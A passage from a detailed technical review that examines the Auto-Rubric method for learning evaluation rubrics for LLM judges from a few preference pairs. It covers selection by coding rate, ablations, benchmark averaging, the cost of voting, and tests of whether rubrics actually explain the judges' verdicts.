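In the other case the rule stops the search after the seventh batch, as in the HelpSteer3 run. The criteria could have a uniform cosine of 0.8 without repeating one another, because they are all short instructions about what makes a response good, written by one model in one style, and their embeddings may reflect that shared form. So neither the flat curve nor the stop at 70 pairs shows that preferences are simple.

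The negative gain is better evidence, because the gain stays positive in both columns however many batches follow. Suppose the set has 50 criteria at right angles and the sixth batch of 10 mixes new criteria with exact copies. The rate falls if seven or more of the 10 are copies, and the gain clears the threshold of 0.002 only if at least five are new. Real criteria are neither exact copies nor perfectly independent, but a fall still indicates that much of the sixth batch repeated earlier material.

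That repetition may still come more from the model than from the annotators. Qwen3-32B wrote every criterion, and it may have only a few ways to explain why one response is better. If it describes ten different reasons for a preference as "clearer and better organised", the coding rate will register repetition even though the annotators' reasons differed. A developer could check this by having a different model write criteria for the same 70 pairs and measuring how much the new criteria add.

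The formula omits a factor that also affects the stopping point. Yu and colleagues' version multiplies the term inside the determinant by d, the number of dimensions in each vector, and a textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), keeps that factor. If d were restored for embeddings of 1,024 dimensions, a common size, going from 50 to 60 criteria at right angles would add about 16.7 to the rate instead of 0.012, while adding ten exact copies would subtract about 1.1. A batch of one new criterion and nine copies would still raise the rate, so the search would continue for much longer.

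Leaving out d has the same effect as using the original formula with a much larger tolerance. For 1,024 dimensions, an ε of 0.5 becomes 16, although the vectors are only 1 unit long. Yu and colleagues describe the coding rate as the average number of bits needed to store each vector to within the tolerance, and at a tolerance of 16 no bits would be needed. *Auto-Rubric*'s version still ranks varied sets above repetitive ones, but it no longer measures information in that sense, and the threshold of 0.002 has no natural meaning. Changing the embedding model or ε is likely to change the stopping point.

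### Merging the selection into five themes

A language model then groups the selected criteria under at most five themes, each with a few concrete checks. The prompt specifies independent, non-conflicting themes and wording that a non-expert can understand without looking anything up. For HelpSteer3, the themes are factual accuracy, strict adherence to the prompt, clarity and organisation, comprehensive detail, and fidelity to a story's characters and context.

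The first four themes have close counterparts in the rubric from UltraFeedback, whose fifth theme is ethical responsibility and alignment with the user. So the four general themes recur across the two datasets, while the fifth depends on the data. The developer sets the number of themes in advance, so the fact that there are five isn't a finding about preferences.

Xie and colleagues changed the checks between versions of the paper. The first version called them "tips", and its prompt asked for tips that focus on particular queries. The later prompt asks for "concrete verification checks", and the published results are much more general:

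| Theme | Tip in the first version | Check in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive detail (HelpSteer3) | For a tax-proportional legislature, cover representation quotas and constitutional considerations | Give concrete details, examples or steps where they help |
| Narrative fidelity (HelpSteer3) | Keep Jade's tone authoritative yet professional | Keep characters' behaviour and way of speaking consistent |
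| Factual accuracy (UltraFeedback) | Don't accept false premises such as birds producing seeds | Correct misconceptions in the prompt clearly and politely |

The general checks are easier to apply to a new query, but they lose some of the precision that helped the original criteria pass on their own pairs. For instance, "Keep Jade's tone authoritative yet professional" specifies how Jade should sound, but with the later check the judge has to work that out from the conversation.

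Merging also discards far more than the coding-rate search does. In the first HelpSteer3 rubric, it reduced about 60 selected criteria to 20 tips under five themes. Rerunning the merged rubric on the 70 pairs would take only 70 judge calls, and a low score would mean that merging had removed something important.

### What selection and structure contribute

*Auto-Rubric* tests both steps by replacing them with simpler alternatives. Qwen3-32B is the judge throughout.

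| Rubric | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.55% | 85.67% |
| Random selection of criteria | 79.11% | 86.80% |
| Flat list without themes | 81.14% | 87.41% |
| Themes without checks | 80.77% | 87.59% |
| Full method | 82.27% | 88.11% |

Selecting by coding rate beats random selection by 3.16 points on RewardBench 2, or about 59 queries. This gap is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.35 across repeated runs of the full method, although rubrics from random selections may vary more. The result supports the idea that variety is useful in a rubric.

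Yet the random selection scores 3.56 points above the judge with no rubric, which is 53% of the full method's 6.72-point gain. On RM-Bench the share is 46%. About half of the benefit therefore comes from having a rubric made of criteria written for these pairs, and doesn't depend on the coding rate.

The meaning of the 3.16-point gap depends on the size of the pool. If both methods choose 60 criteria from the same 70, their selections share at least 50. The whole gap would then have to come from at most 10 differing criteria, even after merging reduces each selection to five themes. That would suggest that merging is very sensitive to its input, or that one unlucky random draw exaggerated the gap. The gap is easier to explain if the random selection was much smaller or came from a larger pool. Repeating the random selection ten or twenty times would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

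Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, provide some evidence that not just any plausible text in the judge's prompt would have helped as much as the random selection. They had Qwen3-8B write a rubric for each query in the hard part of RM-Bench, and gave the rubrics to a judge they had trained from the same model. On 300 queries, the judge's accuracy was 61.0% without a rubric, 62.4% with a randomly chosen one, 74.7% with one that GPT-5 rated highly, and 49.3% with one it rated poorly. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so a developer without labels could not reproduce that selection.

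These results make it less likely that the random selection in *Auto-Rubric* helped only because it gave the judge a rubric. But they don't rule it out, because C2 used query-specific rubrics and a smaller judge. A better comparison would be a general rubric that Qwen3-32B writes without seeing any pairs. If that also scored about 79% on RewardBench 2, the labels would account for only the last three points.

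Grouping the criteria into themes helps modestly, but matters less than selecting them. A flat list scores 1.13 points below the full method on RewardBench 2 and 0.70 below on RM-Bench, keeping 83% and 71% of the gains. Themes without any checks do about as well as the flat list, so five broad sentences give a judge most of the benefit. Xie and colleagues also tried grouping the criteria as general ones with optional additions, but this scored 80.01% on RewardBench 2, lower than the flat list, so grouping does not always help.

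### What the figure of 70 pairs includes

Xie and colleagues drew the 70 pairs from 4,626 in the HelpSteer3 training data, or 1.5% of them. They compare the 70 with the 26 million pairs used to train one conventional reward model and claim a 370,000-fold reduction. The arithmetic is correct, but the two numbers measure different kinds of work.

Most of the judge's ability comes from Qwen3-32B's earlier training on vast amounts of text and on how to respond well. The model scores 75.55% on RewardBench 2 without the rubric, and the rubric learned from the 70 pairs adds less than 7 points. Conventional reward models also start from a trained language model, but they must learn from preference pairs how to turn its knowledge into a score, whereas a judge can already compare two responses when prompted.

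Each pair had three to five annotators, so the 70 labels represent 210 to 350 individual judgements. The first version of *Auto-Rubric* also used the annotators' written reasons. Its prompt includes the instruction to "carefully read the critics provided by human experts" before writing criteria. Seventy labels without written reasons may therefore not work as well.

The count of 70 excludes labels that guided some design decisions. Xie and colleagues compared rubrics from Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet on benchmarks including RewardBench 2, and chose Qwen3-32B for their main experiments because its rubrics helped other models most. They also report main results on RewardBench 2, so this is a form of selection, though a mild one because there were only three candidates.

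Across five runs, each with a different sample of 70 pairs, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.45 points on every benchmark, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky sample. The scores could be stable because 70 pairs are enough to identify what people prefer, or because Qwen3-32B writes much the same general advice whichever pairs it is given. Either would produce similar scores across samples, so the repeated runs can't distinguish between them.

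### Accuracy against the number of pairs

A curve of accuracy against the number of pairs would be more informative than the coding-rate curve that Xie and colleagues give as evidence of convergence. The coding rate measures variety, so it can flatten while accuracy is still rising, or keep rising after accuracy has stopped. Measuring accuracy at 0, 10, 30, 70 and 200 pairs would show whether the stopping rule ends the search at a sensible point. If 10 pairs did as well as 70, the method would need fewer pairs than claimed, but the labels would be contributing even less.

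Liu, Yan and colleagues measured such a curve, though for a different method and with much more data. They trained a rubric generator, a model that writes a new rubric for each comparison, and gave its rubrics to an untrained Qwen3-8B judge. The average score over three benchmarks was 85.6% with 1,000 training examples and 86.0% with 12,000. The same judge averaged 76.4% without rubrics, so the first 1,000 examples gave nearly all the improvement. When they trained the judge as well, its accuracy rose between 1,000 and 3,000 examples and then changed little up to 20,000.

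This suggests that methods using rubrics need far fewer labels than the hundreds of thousands common in conventional reward modelling. It doesn't show that 70 labels are enough, because the curve starts at 1,000.

The table compares how many labelled pairs several methods use. The OpenRubrics figure is the size of the whole dataset, as Liu, Yan and colleagues report it.

| Method | Labelled pairs | Use of the pairs |
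|---|---|---|
| *Auto-Rubric* | 70 | Writing and testing criteria for one general rubric |
| CDRRM | 3,000, plus 3,000 for a trained judge | Training a rubric generator and, optionally, a judge |
| C2 | 5,000 | Training a rubric generator and a judge |
| OpenRubrics | 35,600 | Data for training rubric generators and judges |

The methods in the lower three rows change a model's weights and produce a new rubric each time, so they need more examples than a method that writes one rubric and leaves the weights unchanged. The methods also differ in how much they rely on stronger models. CDRRM's training rubrics come from Qwen3-235B, which is about 29 times the size of the 8B generator that learns from them, while Kawabata and Sugawara use only rubrics that the 8B model wrote itself. With a strong enough teacher, a developer can use fewer labels, but part of the cost then shifts from paying annotators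 to running the larger model.

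## Measuring what the rubric adds to the judge

The rubric's contribution to a judge's accuracy is its accuracy with the rubric minus its accuracy without it, and this difference depends on what the prompt contains in place of the rubric.

A fair test changes only the guidance and keeps the judge, the queries, the sampling temperature and the number of votes the same. Comparing the rubric with no guidance shows whether it helps at all. Comparing it with a few labelled pairs in the prompt (in-context learning) shows whether it was worth turning pairs into criteria. Comparing it with a general, human-written evaluation prompt shows whether the labels were needed, and comparing it with principles from another inference method shows whether the choice of inference method matters.

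### The main comparison

Xie and colleagues learned one rubric from HelpSteer3 and one from UltraFeedback, and used each unchanged on all four benchmarks. To balance stable scores against cost, they had the judge vote ten times per query on RewardBench 2 (voting@10), five times on RewardBench and JudgeBench, and once on RM-Bench. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a plain mean of the four scores in the last column.

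| Judge and guidance | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 92.93 | 74.37 | 86.90 | 73.14 | 81.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, five example pairs | 90.18 | 72.57 | 86.83 | 67.71 | 79.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 rubric | 93.50 | 80.91 | 88.28 | 75.71 | 84.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, UltraFeedback rubric | 93.10 | 80.54 | 88.60 | 75.43 | 84.42 |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 92.96 | 75.55 | 85.67 | 75.71 | 82.47 |
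| Qwen3-32B, five example pairs | 90.82 | 75.24 | 85.91 | 74.00 | 81.49 |
| Qwen3-32B, HelpSteer3 rubric | 93.80 | 82.27 | 88.11 | 80.86 | 86.26 |
| Qwen3-32B, UltraFeedback rubric | 93.03 | 80.69 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 85.09 |

A judge given either rubric outscores an unguided judge on every benchmark. The HelpSteer3 rubric adds 2.8 points on average for the 8B judge and 3.8 for the 32B judge, but the gains vary widely across benchmarks. RewardBench 2 accounts for 59% of the 8B judge's total gain and 44% of the 32B judge's. On RewardBench, where the unguided judges already score about 93%, each rubric adds less than one point.

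### How many queries a gain represents

JudgeBench has 350 pairs written by GPT-4o and a second set of 270 built from Claude-3-class responses, as *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) notes. Xie and colleagues must have used the first set, because the 8B judge's scores of 73.14% and 75.71% correspond to 256 and 265 pairs out of 350, and neither score gives a whole number of pairs out of 270. The rubric's gain of 2.57 points is therefore nine pairs.

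An accuracy near 75% on 350 pairs has a standard error of about 2.3 points. That applies to one score alone, and a comparison of two prompts on the same pairs can be more precise because most verdicts don't change. Let b be the number of pairs that the rubric turns from wrong to right, c the number that it turns from right to wrong, and n the number of pairs in the benchmark. Then, if there is no real effect,

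gain = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n

With b = 9 and c = 0, the gain would be three standard errors, which is strong evidence. With b = 35 and c = 26, the net gain would still be nine pairs, but that is only about 1.2 standard errors. A net gain of nine reaches two standard errors only if b + c, the number of pairs where the rubric changed whether the judge was right, is about 20 or less. This number matters as much as the net gain, and it can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures.

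The same calculation helps distinguish the solid results from the doubtful ones. The 32B judge gains 18 pairs on JudgeBench, which reaches two standard errors only if the rubric changed the outcome on no more than about 80 pairs. The 8B judge gains 17 pairs out of 2,985 on RewardBench, which reaches two standard errors only if no more than about 70 changed. On RewardBench 2, the 8B judge gains about 122 queries out of 1,865. That gain would be 2.8 standard errors even if the rubric had changed the outcome on every query, so chance is a poor explanation.

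RM-Bench is harder to assess this way. Its 1,327 queries yield 11,943 comparisons, but the nine comparisons for a query share the same few responses, and the judge tends to get them right or wrong together. Treating them as independent would make the standard error too small.

The standard deviations across five samples of training pairs are small, but they measure only how much the score varies when the rubric changes and the benchmark stays the same. JudgeBench's 350 pairs are a sample of the comparisons a judge could face, and the rubric might help more or less on a different 350.

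### Other kinds of guidance

Five example pairs lower the judge's score in seven of the eight comparisons. The worst case is the 8B judge on JudgeBench, which gets 19 fewer pairs right than with no guidance. The rubric is clearly better than these examples, but it also draws on more information, since it is based on 70 pairs rather than five.

The choice of examples may also matter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label new preference pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs included in each prompt. A reward model trained on these labels scored 0.9 points higher than one trained on labels made without the examples. This evidence is indirect, because the score measures the trained model rather than the labelling, but it suggests that a stronger baseline would search the 70 pairs for the five most similar to each query. An example about dietary restrictions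 is more likely to help with the dinner pair than one about the history of cartoons.

Inverse Constitutional AI comes closer to matching the learned rubric. Qwen3-8B averages 84.45% over the four benchmarks with its principles, 84.60% with the HelpSteer3 rubric, and 84.42% with the UltraFeedback rubric. Judging about two more JudgeBench pairs correctly would close the 0.15-point gap in the average, so for this judge the result gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. Both methods outperform the unguided judge by more than 2.5 points. The benefit seems to come from having sensible general principles in the prompt, however the developer obtained them.

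Xie and colleagues also tested the hand-written evaluation prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries. With this prompt, Qwen3-32B scores 83.22% on RewardBench 2, compared with 82.27% with the learned rubric. The difference is about 18 queries, too few to show that the hand-written prompt is better. But on RewardBench 2, where the learned rubric has its largest gain, a developer could get the same benefit without any preference pairs.

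The labels could still help a team with unusual requirements. It may have no ready-made prompt that expresses them, and labelling 70 pairs could be easier than writing a good description. Benchmarks of general quality can't demonstrate this advantage, because people have been writing general evaluation prompts for years. A better test would use preferences that a stranger couldn't guess, such as one publisher's house style, and compare the learned rubric with a prompt that an editor wrote in an hour.

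An unguided judge's performance also depends on its prompt. When Malik and colleagues tested language models as judges, they tried two prompts for each model, one asking for the best of four responses and one asking for a rating of each response alone, and reported the better result. If a study compares a rubric with only one plain prompt, some of the rubric's measured gain may come from a poor choice of baseline prompt.

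### Trained reward models

The result *Auto-Rubric* emphasises most is that Qwen3-8B with a rubric beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a fully trained reward model built from the same base. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the reward model on 26 million preference pairs. It averages 81.98% over the four benchmarks, 2.6 points below the rubric-guided judge.

The first version of the paper also claims the top score on all four benchmarks for Qwen3-235B, the largest judge tested. Two of the scores come from the HelpSteer3 rubric and two from the UltraFeedback rubric, so no single system achieved all four. The trained rivals also included only one Skywork model, although stronger ones had been public for three months.

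| System | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 81.98 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 88.33 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 90.93 |
| Qwen3-235B, HelpSteer3 rubric | 94.87 | 86.46 | 89.51 | 85.43 | 89.07 |

The third model in the table averages 90.93%, above every rubric-guided judge that Xie and colleagues list. It has 8 billion parameters, while the largest judge has 235 billion. Its training data includes the 26 million pairs, plus some of another 14 million that were rejected during curation and had their labels reversed. The largest judge is still ahead on JudgeBench, where style gives little help.

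So the comparison with trained models depends heavily on the choice of trained model. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a good general judge with a page of criteria can match a respectable trained reward model without training. It doesn't show that 70 preference pairs can replace 26 million when the larger dataset is available and well curated.

### Two ways of averaging

Even the comparison with the Qwen-based Skywork model is less favourable than it looks, because the Skywork score on RewardBench 2 weights each subset equally, as the official rule requires, and the rubric-guided judge's score doesn't. The six subset scores that Liu, Zeng and colleagues report for their Qwen3-8B model have an unweighted mean of exactly 78.2%.

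The table below shows both kinds of average, recalculated from the printed subset scores. The last column leaves out the ties subset, which has its own scoring rule. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison, which Malik and colleagues tested without a rubric.

| System | Each subset equal | Each query equal | Each subset equal, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no rubric | 70.9 | 75.6 | 73.7 |
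| Qwen3-32B, HelpSteer3 rubric | 79.4 | 82.3 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no rubric | 79.5 | 80.4 | 79.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 86.5 | 90.8 | 87.1 |

The published claim is that Qwen3-8B scores 80.91% with the rubric, against 78.20% for the trained model. The 80.91% equals 1,509 correct answers out of 1,865, so this score also appears to weight every query equally. Weighted the same way, the trained model scores about 84.3%, which puts Qwen3-8B about 3.4 points behind it rather than 2.7 points ahead.

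The Ties subset complicates this further. Qwen3-32B's printed Ties scores, 56.86% and 82.35%, correspond to 58 and 84 of the subset's 102 queries. This suggests that Xie and colleagues gave one point per correct query, while the official score also depends on the margins between right and wrong answers. A trained model's Ties score therefore isn't comparable with theirs under either average. With Ties removed and the remaining subsets weighted equally, the rubric-guided 32B judge scores half a point below the trained 8B model.

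Equal weights make the rubric's own effect look bigger, raising the 32B judge's gain from 6.7 points to 8.5. Half of those 8.5 points come from ties, and without ties the gain is 5.1. The gain is positive under all three averages, but its size depends on which one is used.

The other benchmarks show the same pattern. On RM-Bench, weighting Qwen3-32B's domain scores by the number of queries gives 85.67% without the rubric and 88.12% with it. The benchmark's own rule averages the domains, which gives about 81.2% and 84.2%. Skywork, the trained 8B model, scores 82.6%. If that score follows the benchmark's rule, the 32B judge beats Skywork only with the rubric, whereas the published figures put the judge three points ahead even without it. On RewardBench, the judges' scores all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 2,985, although the official score averages the sections.

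The effect can be large on JudgeBench, where Liu, Zeng and colleagues average the four categories equally, so the 42 coding pairs count as much as the 154 knowledge pairs. They report 86.2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting. Its category scores work out to 283 correct pairs out of 350, or 80.86%, the same score as Qwen3-32B with the HelpSteer3 rubric. The published numbers would make o3-mini look five points better. The correction favours the rubric here, since the trained Qwen3-8B model falls from 73.4% to about 71.7%.

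None of this affects the comparison between a judge with a rubric and the same judge without one, as long as both use the same average.

### Votes and running cost

A trained reward model usually gives the same number each time it reads the same response, whereas a judge's sampled verdicts vary, and voting reduces that variation. If each verdict is right with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that a majority of k votes is right, for odd k, is

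P(majority right) = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i above k/2

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of k. On a query with p = 0.7, five votes raise the chance of a right answer to 84% and eleven raise it to 92%. On a query with p = 0.4, the same numbers of votes lower it to 32% and 25%. Voting makes the judge more consistent in whichever direction it already leans, and can't correct a mistake that it makes most of the time.

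This fits the curves that Xie and colleagues report for RewardBench 2. Accuracy improves most between one vote and five, and is nearly flat after ten. With 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 votes, the judge scores six to seven points higher with the rubric than without it. So voting doesn't explain the gain from the rubric, and more votes would not give the judge the same benefit without it.

Repeated votes cost money. RewardBench has 5,970 responses, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, so a trained model needs 5,970 passes to score them all. A pairwise judge with five votes per pair makes 14,925 calls, and each call takes more computation than a pass because the judge reads both responses and the rubric, then writes an explanation.

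Xie and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but don't measure it in time or tokens. A rough estimate could use invented lengths of 100 tokens (word fragments) for the query, 400 for each response, 500 for the rubric and 300 for the written verdict.

| System, for one pair | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Judge with rubric, one vote | 1,400 | 300 | 1,700 |
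| Judge with rubric, ten votes | 14,000 | 3,000 | 17,000 |
| The same, reading the prompt only once | 1,400 | 3,000 | 4,400 |

If the two models are the same size, ten votes from the judge need about 17 times as much computation as the trained model, or about four times as much if the software stores the processed prompt and reuses it. A 32B judge needs roughly four times as much computation as an 8B one. The judge is also slower than you would expect from these totals, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict would need far more computation.

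Most of this token use comes from having a judge that writes and votes, with or without a rubric. Under the same assumptions, an unguided judge with ten votes and a stored prompt uses 3,900 tokens, so the rubric adds only about 13%. Five example pairs would add about 4,500 tokens of reading, which is more than the rubric adds, and they are also less accurate.

The gap also grows with the number of candidates. To choose among eight responses, a trained model scores each one once. A pairwise judge can run a knockout tournament, as *Beyond Rubrics* does, which takes seven comparisons, or 35 calls with five votes per comparison. An occasional evaluation of this kind costs little compared with collecting millions of preferences, but a service that ranks responses all day could soon spend more on running the judge than on training a reward model.

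### A later test with a newer judge

The Qwen3 judges date from 2025. Newer models might already apply most of the advice in a general rubric, which would shrink the gain. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) offers some evidence on this, but it tests its own method, Eval-Skill, and doesn't rerun *Auto-Rubric*.

Eval-Skill writes fixed guidance for each subset of RewardBench 2 from 100 labelled cases in that subset, then tests it on the remaining queries. The guidance, called a skill, contains rubric-like principles and a comparison procedure. The method generates several procedures, keeps those that score best on the 100 cases, and then adds principles. A simpler version, the "naive skill", skips the search. The scores below are equally weighted averages over five subsets and leave out ties.

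| Guidance | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.04 | 68.27 |
| Naive skill | 62.92 | 84.91 |
| Eval-Skill | 70.48 | 86.78 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newer and stronger judge, gains 18.5 points, more than Qwen3-8B, so a newer model can still benefit a great deal from written guidance. Nearly all of this gain comes with the naive version, much as the hand-written prompt matched the learned rubric on Qwen3-32B. The search matters more for the weaker judge, Qwen3-8B.

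Part of the large gain probably comes from learning the benchmark's conventions. For example, the guidance for the safety subset comes from 100 cases that follow the same refusal rules as the test cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score there rises from 68.0% to 96.4%. The HelpSteer3 rubric lacked this advantage because its 70 pairs came from a different dataset. The judge also gains 31 points on the instruction-following subset, which counts for a fifth of the average but has only 60 queries left for testing after the 100 used for guidance are removed.

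The two papers also report different baselines: Qwen3-8B with no guidance scores 74.37% on RewardBench 2 in one and 57.04% in the other. Different averaging is unlikely to explain much of this gap, since changing the weights and removing ties lowers Qwen3-32B's unguided score by only about two points. Differences in the prompt, the ten votes, and whether the model reasoned before answering may account for the rest. The 17-point gap is larger than any gain from a rubric in the main comparison, so subtracting one paper's baseline from the other's guided score would not measure the rubric's effect.

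## Whether the rubric explains the verdicts

If a judge gets more pairs right with a rubric, the rubric has affected its verdicts, but not necessarily through the criteria written in it. *Auto-Rubric* calls its rubrics interpretable, which can mean several things. A rubric is readable if a person can understand its criteria and object to them. It is faithful if the criteria account for the judge's verdicts. It is editable if changing a criterion changes the verdicts as the developer intended.

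Readability is easy to establish. The fifth theme of the HelpSteer3 rubric asks for narrative and contextual fidelity, and its checks amount to this:

- Keep the voice, tone and persona that the prompt sets, and have characters speak and behave consistently.
- Don't contradict earlier turns, the setting, the relationships or the rules of the fictional world.
- Suit the genre and the audience, without sudden changes of tone.
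- In role-play, respond from inside the scene and avoid generic checklists.

A team building a mental-health service might object to the last check. The first version of the rubric applied it to therapeutic role-play, where it favoured joining in the patient's imaginary world over clinical checklists. The team can see that line and delete it, but this will change the verdicts only if the judge was using it.

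### Coverage, precision and contribution

*Auto-Rubric* measures each theme on a set of test pairs in three ways. For a theme r in the full rubric R:

Coverage(r) = share of pairs on which the judge, given only r, prefers one response and doesn't declare a tie

Precision(r) = share of those pairs on which it prefers the labelled winner

Contribution(r) = Accuracy(R) − Accuracy(R without r)

Coverage and precision are what Feedback Forensics calls relevance and accuracy. The last column of the table is an addition, calculated as coverage × (2 × precision − 1). It gives right verdicts minus wrong ones per 100 pairs when the judge has only that theme.

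| Theme | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Contribution (points) | Right minus wrong, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 91.91 | 62.78 | 4.42 | 23.5 |
| Strict adherence to the prompt | 85.90 | 59.16 | 3.72 | 15.7 |
| Clarity and organisation | 97.92 | 65.07 | 7.09 | 29.5 |
| Comprehensive detail | 97.16 | 65.92 | 4.78 | 30.9 |
| Narrative fidelity | 71.91 | 68.24 | 3.68 | 26.2 |

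Xie and colleagues say only that the test pairs were held out. They don't name the dataset or give the full rubric's accuracy on it, so the single-theme figures can't be compared directly with the full rubric's 82.27% on RewardBench 2, whose pairs may be easier or harder.

A precision of 59% to 68% is better than chance but still weak. A theme can be valid and still score this low, because an annotator's label reflects everything that mattered to them. Even a perfectly applied theme will disagree with the label whenever other considerations outweigh it. On the dinner pair, a judge considering only detail would correctly find the risotto recipe more detailed and choose it, although the annotator preferred the other response.

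Several weak signals can add up to a stronger one. If all five themes voted on every pair, made independent errors and were each right 64% of the time (their average), a majority vote would be right about 75% of the time. Real themes overlap, because a well-organised answer is often thorough too, so their majority vote is probably right less often. If the full rubric scores well above 75% on the same pairs, the judge must be doing more than taking a majority vote. It could be giving different themes more weight on different queries, or using knowledge that isn't in the rubric.

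Removing the clarity theme lowers accuracy by 7.09 points, which is surprising because the whole HelpSteer3 rubric adds less than that for every Qwen3 judge on all four benchmarks. Rubrics may help unusually much on the held-out pairs. If they don't, a rubric without the clarity theme would be worse than no rubric, perhaps because the judge then puts too much weight on length and detail. The paper doesn't report the judge's accuracy on the same pairs with no rubric, which would show which explanation is right.

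The five contributions sum to 23.69 points, so they aren't shares of a total gain. Shapley values would be shares, because they average the effect of adding a theme over every combination of the others. Calculating them for five themes means testing 32 rubrics. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) applies Shapley attribution to judges that answer a checklist.

The judge picked a winner on narrative fidelity in 72% of pairs, which also raises doubts about what it was measuring. Unless most of those pairs are stories or role-play, it must have applied the theme very loosely or based its verdicts on a general impression of the responses. A theme's precision when judged alone also may not carry over to the full rubric, since *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria judged alongside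 it, even when the response is the same.

### General criteria applied to code and mathematics

Xie and colleagues also present cases to show that general criteria work on technical queries. In one, the judge applies a general criterion to code with the wrong return type, and in another, to a calculation that rounds too early.

Suppose a function returns a single string when it should return a list of names, or someone rounds 1/3 to 0.33 before multiplying by 900 and gets 297 instead of 300. A general criterion such as accuracy or following instructions covers both errors, but it doesn't mention return types or rounding. The judge has to know what the function should return, or which step introduced the rounding error.

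The judge certainly relied partly on its own knowledge, but it's unclear what the criterion added. The criterion may have made the judge check something it would otherwise have skipped, or the judge may have noticed the error anyway and cited the criterion because the prompt required it to use the criteria. The judge's written explanation would look the same either way, so testing the criterion's effect requires running the judge without the rubric.

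### Controls with altered rubrics

Removing the rubric shows only whether it made a difference. To find out whether its meaning made the difference, a developer has to replace it with something else:

| Replacement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant criteria of the same length | Whether any list of criteria helps, for example by making the judge think longer |
| The same criteria in another order | Whether the verdict depends on position in the list |
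| Reversed criteria ("prefer the response with more errors") | Whether the judge follows the text when it disagrees with it |

Reversing the criteria is the most informative test. Suppose a judge follows the criteria on a share s of pairs and ignores them on the rest. Reversing them then flips its verdict on a share s of pairs, so the flip rate estimates s, which would be 100% for a perfectly faithful judge.

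*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a predictor given only the text of the rubric, not the response, could guess a judge's verdict better than chance. This association doesn't show that the wording caused the verdicts. It isn't necessarily a fault either, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. But a developer should know how much of a judge's output can be predicted from the rubric alone.

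*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales while leaving the description of each level unchanged, then converted the scores back. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same ratings, apart from random variation. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement was never higher than in a plain repeat run, and it was often lower. The judges in *Auto-Rubric* rank responses instead of rating them, but their prompt uses 1 for the better response, so a tendency to give good answers higher numbers could interfere there too. Swapping the meaning of the ranks would be an easy way to test this.

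Neither study tested the HelpSteer3 rubric. The closest evidence for a whole set of learned principles comes from an older method designed to explain preferences.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI starts from written principles and produces preference labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the labels and look for a short list of principles, a "constitution", with which a language model can reproduce them. The goal is to find out what a dataset rewards. The procedure has five steps:

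1. A language model sees a pair with its label and proposes several principles that would explain the choice, using two different prompts by default.
2. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar principles.
3. One principle is drawn at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair in the dataset and votes for the first response, the second, or "not relevant".
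5. The method drops principles that hurt the reconstruction or that apply to less than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes, and keeps the top few.

Unlike a criterion in *Auto-Rubric*, each principle has to pass a test on the whole dataset to be kept. When Findeis and colleagues removed the testing and filtering steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried. It was no better than chance on the datasets whose preferences conflicted with the model's own.

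That last result helps explain why labels seem to matter so little in *Auto-Rubric*, where even a random selection of criteria gives about half the gain. HelpSteer3 annotators mostly prefer responses that a language model would already rate highly without labels, and labels are needed most when people's preferences differ from the model's ratings.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether inferred principles explain preference labels, using artificial data labelled by known rules. One dataset had 30 pairs that followed three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. A judge can't guess these rules from common sense. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced the labels much better with the inferred principles than without them, and the principles often came close to the real rules. This is stronger evidence of explanation than any benchmark score, because the principles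 could be compared with the rules that produced the labels.

They also ran what amounts to a reversed-rubric control on real data. They flipped all the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences about instruction-following, then learned principles from 65 flipped pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped labels without the principles and 66% with them, so the principles must have changed at least 39% of its verdicts. With about five times as many pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement stayed at about chance when it was given the same principles.

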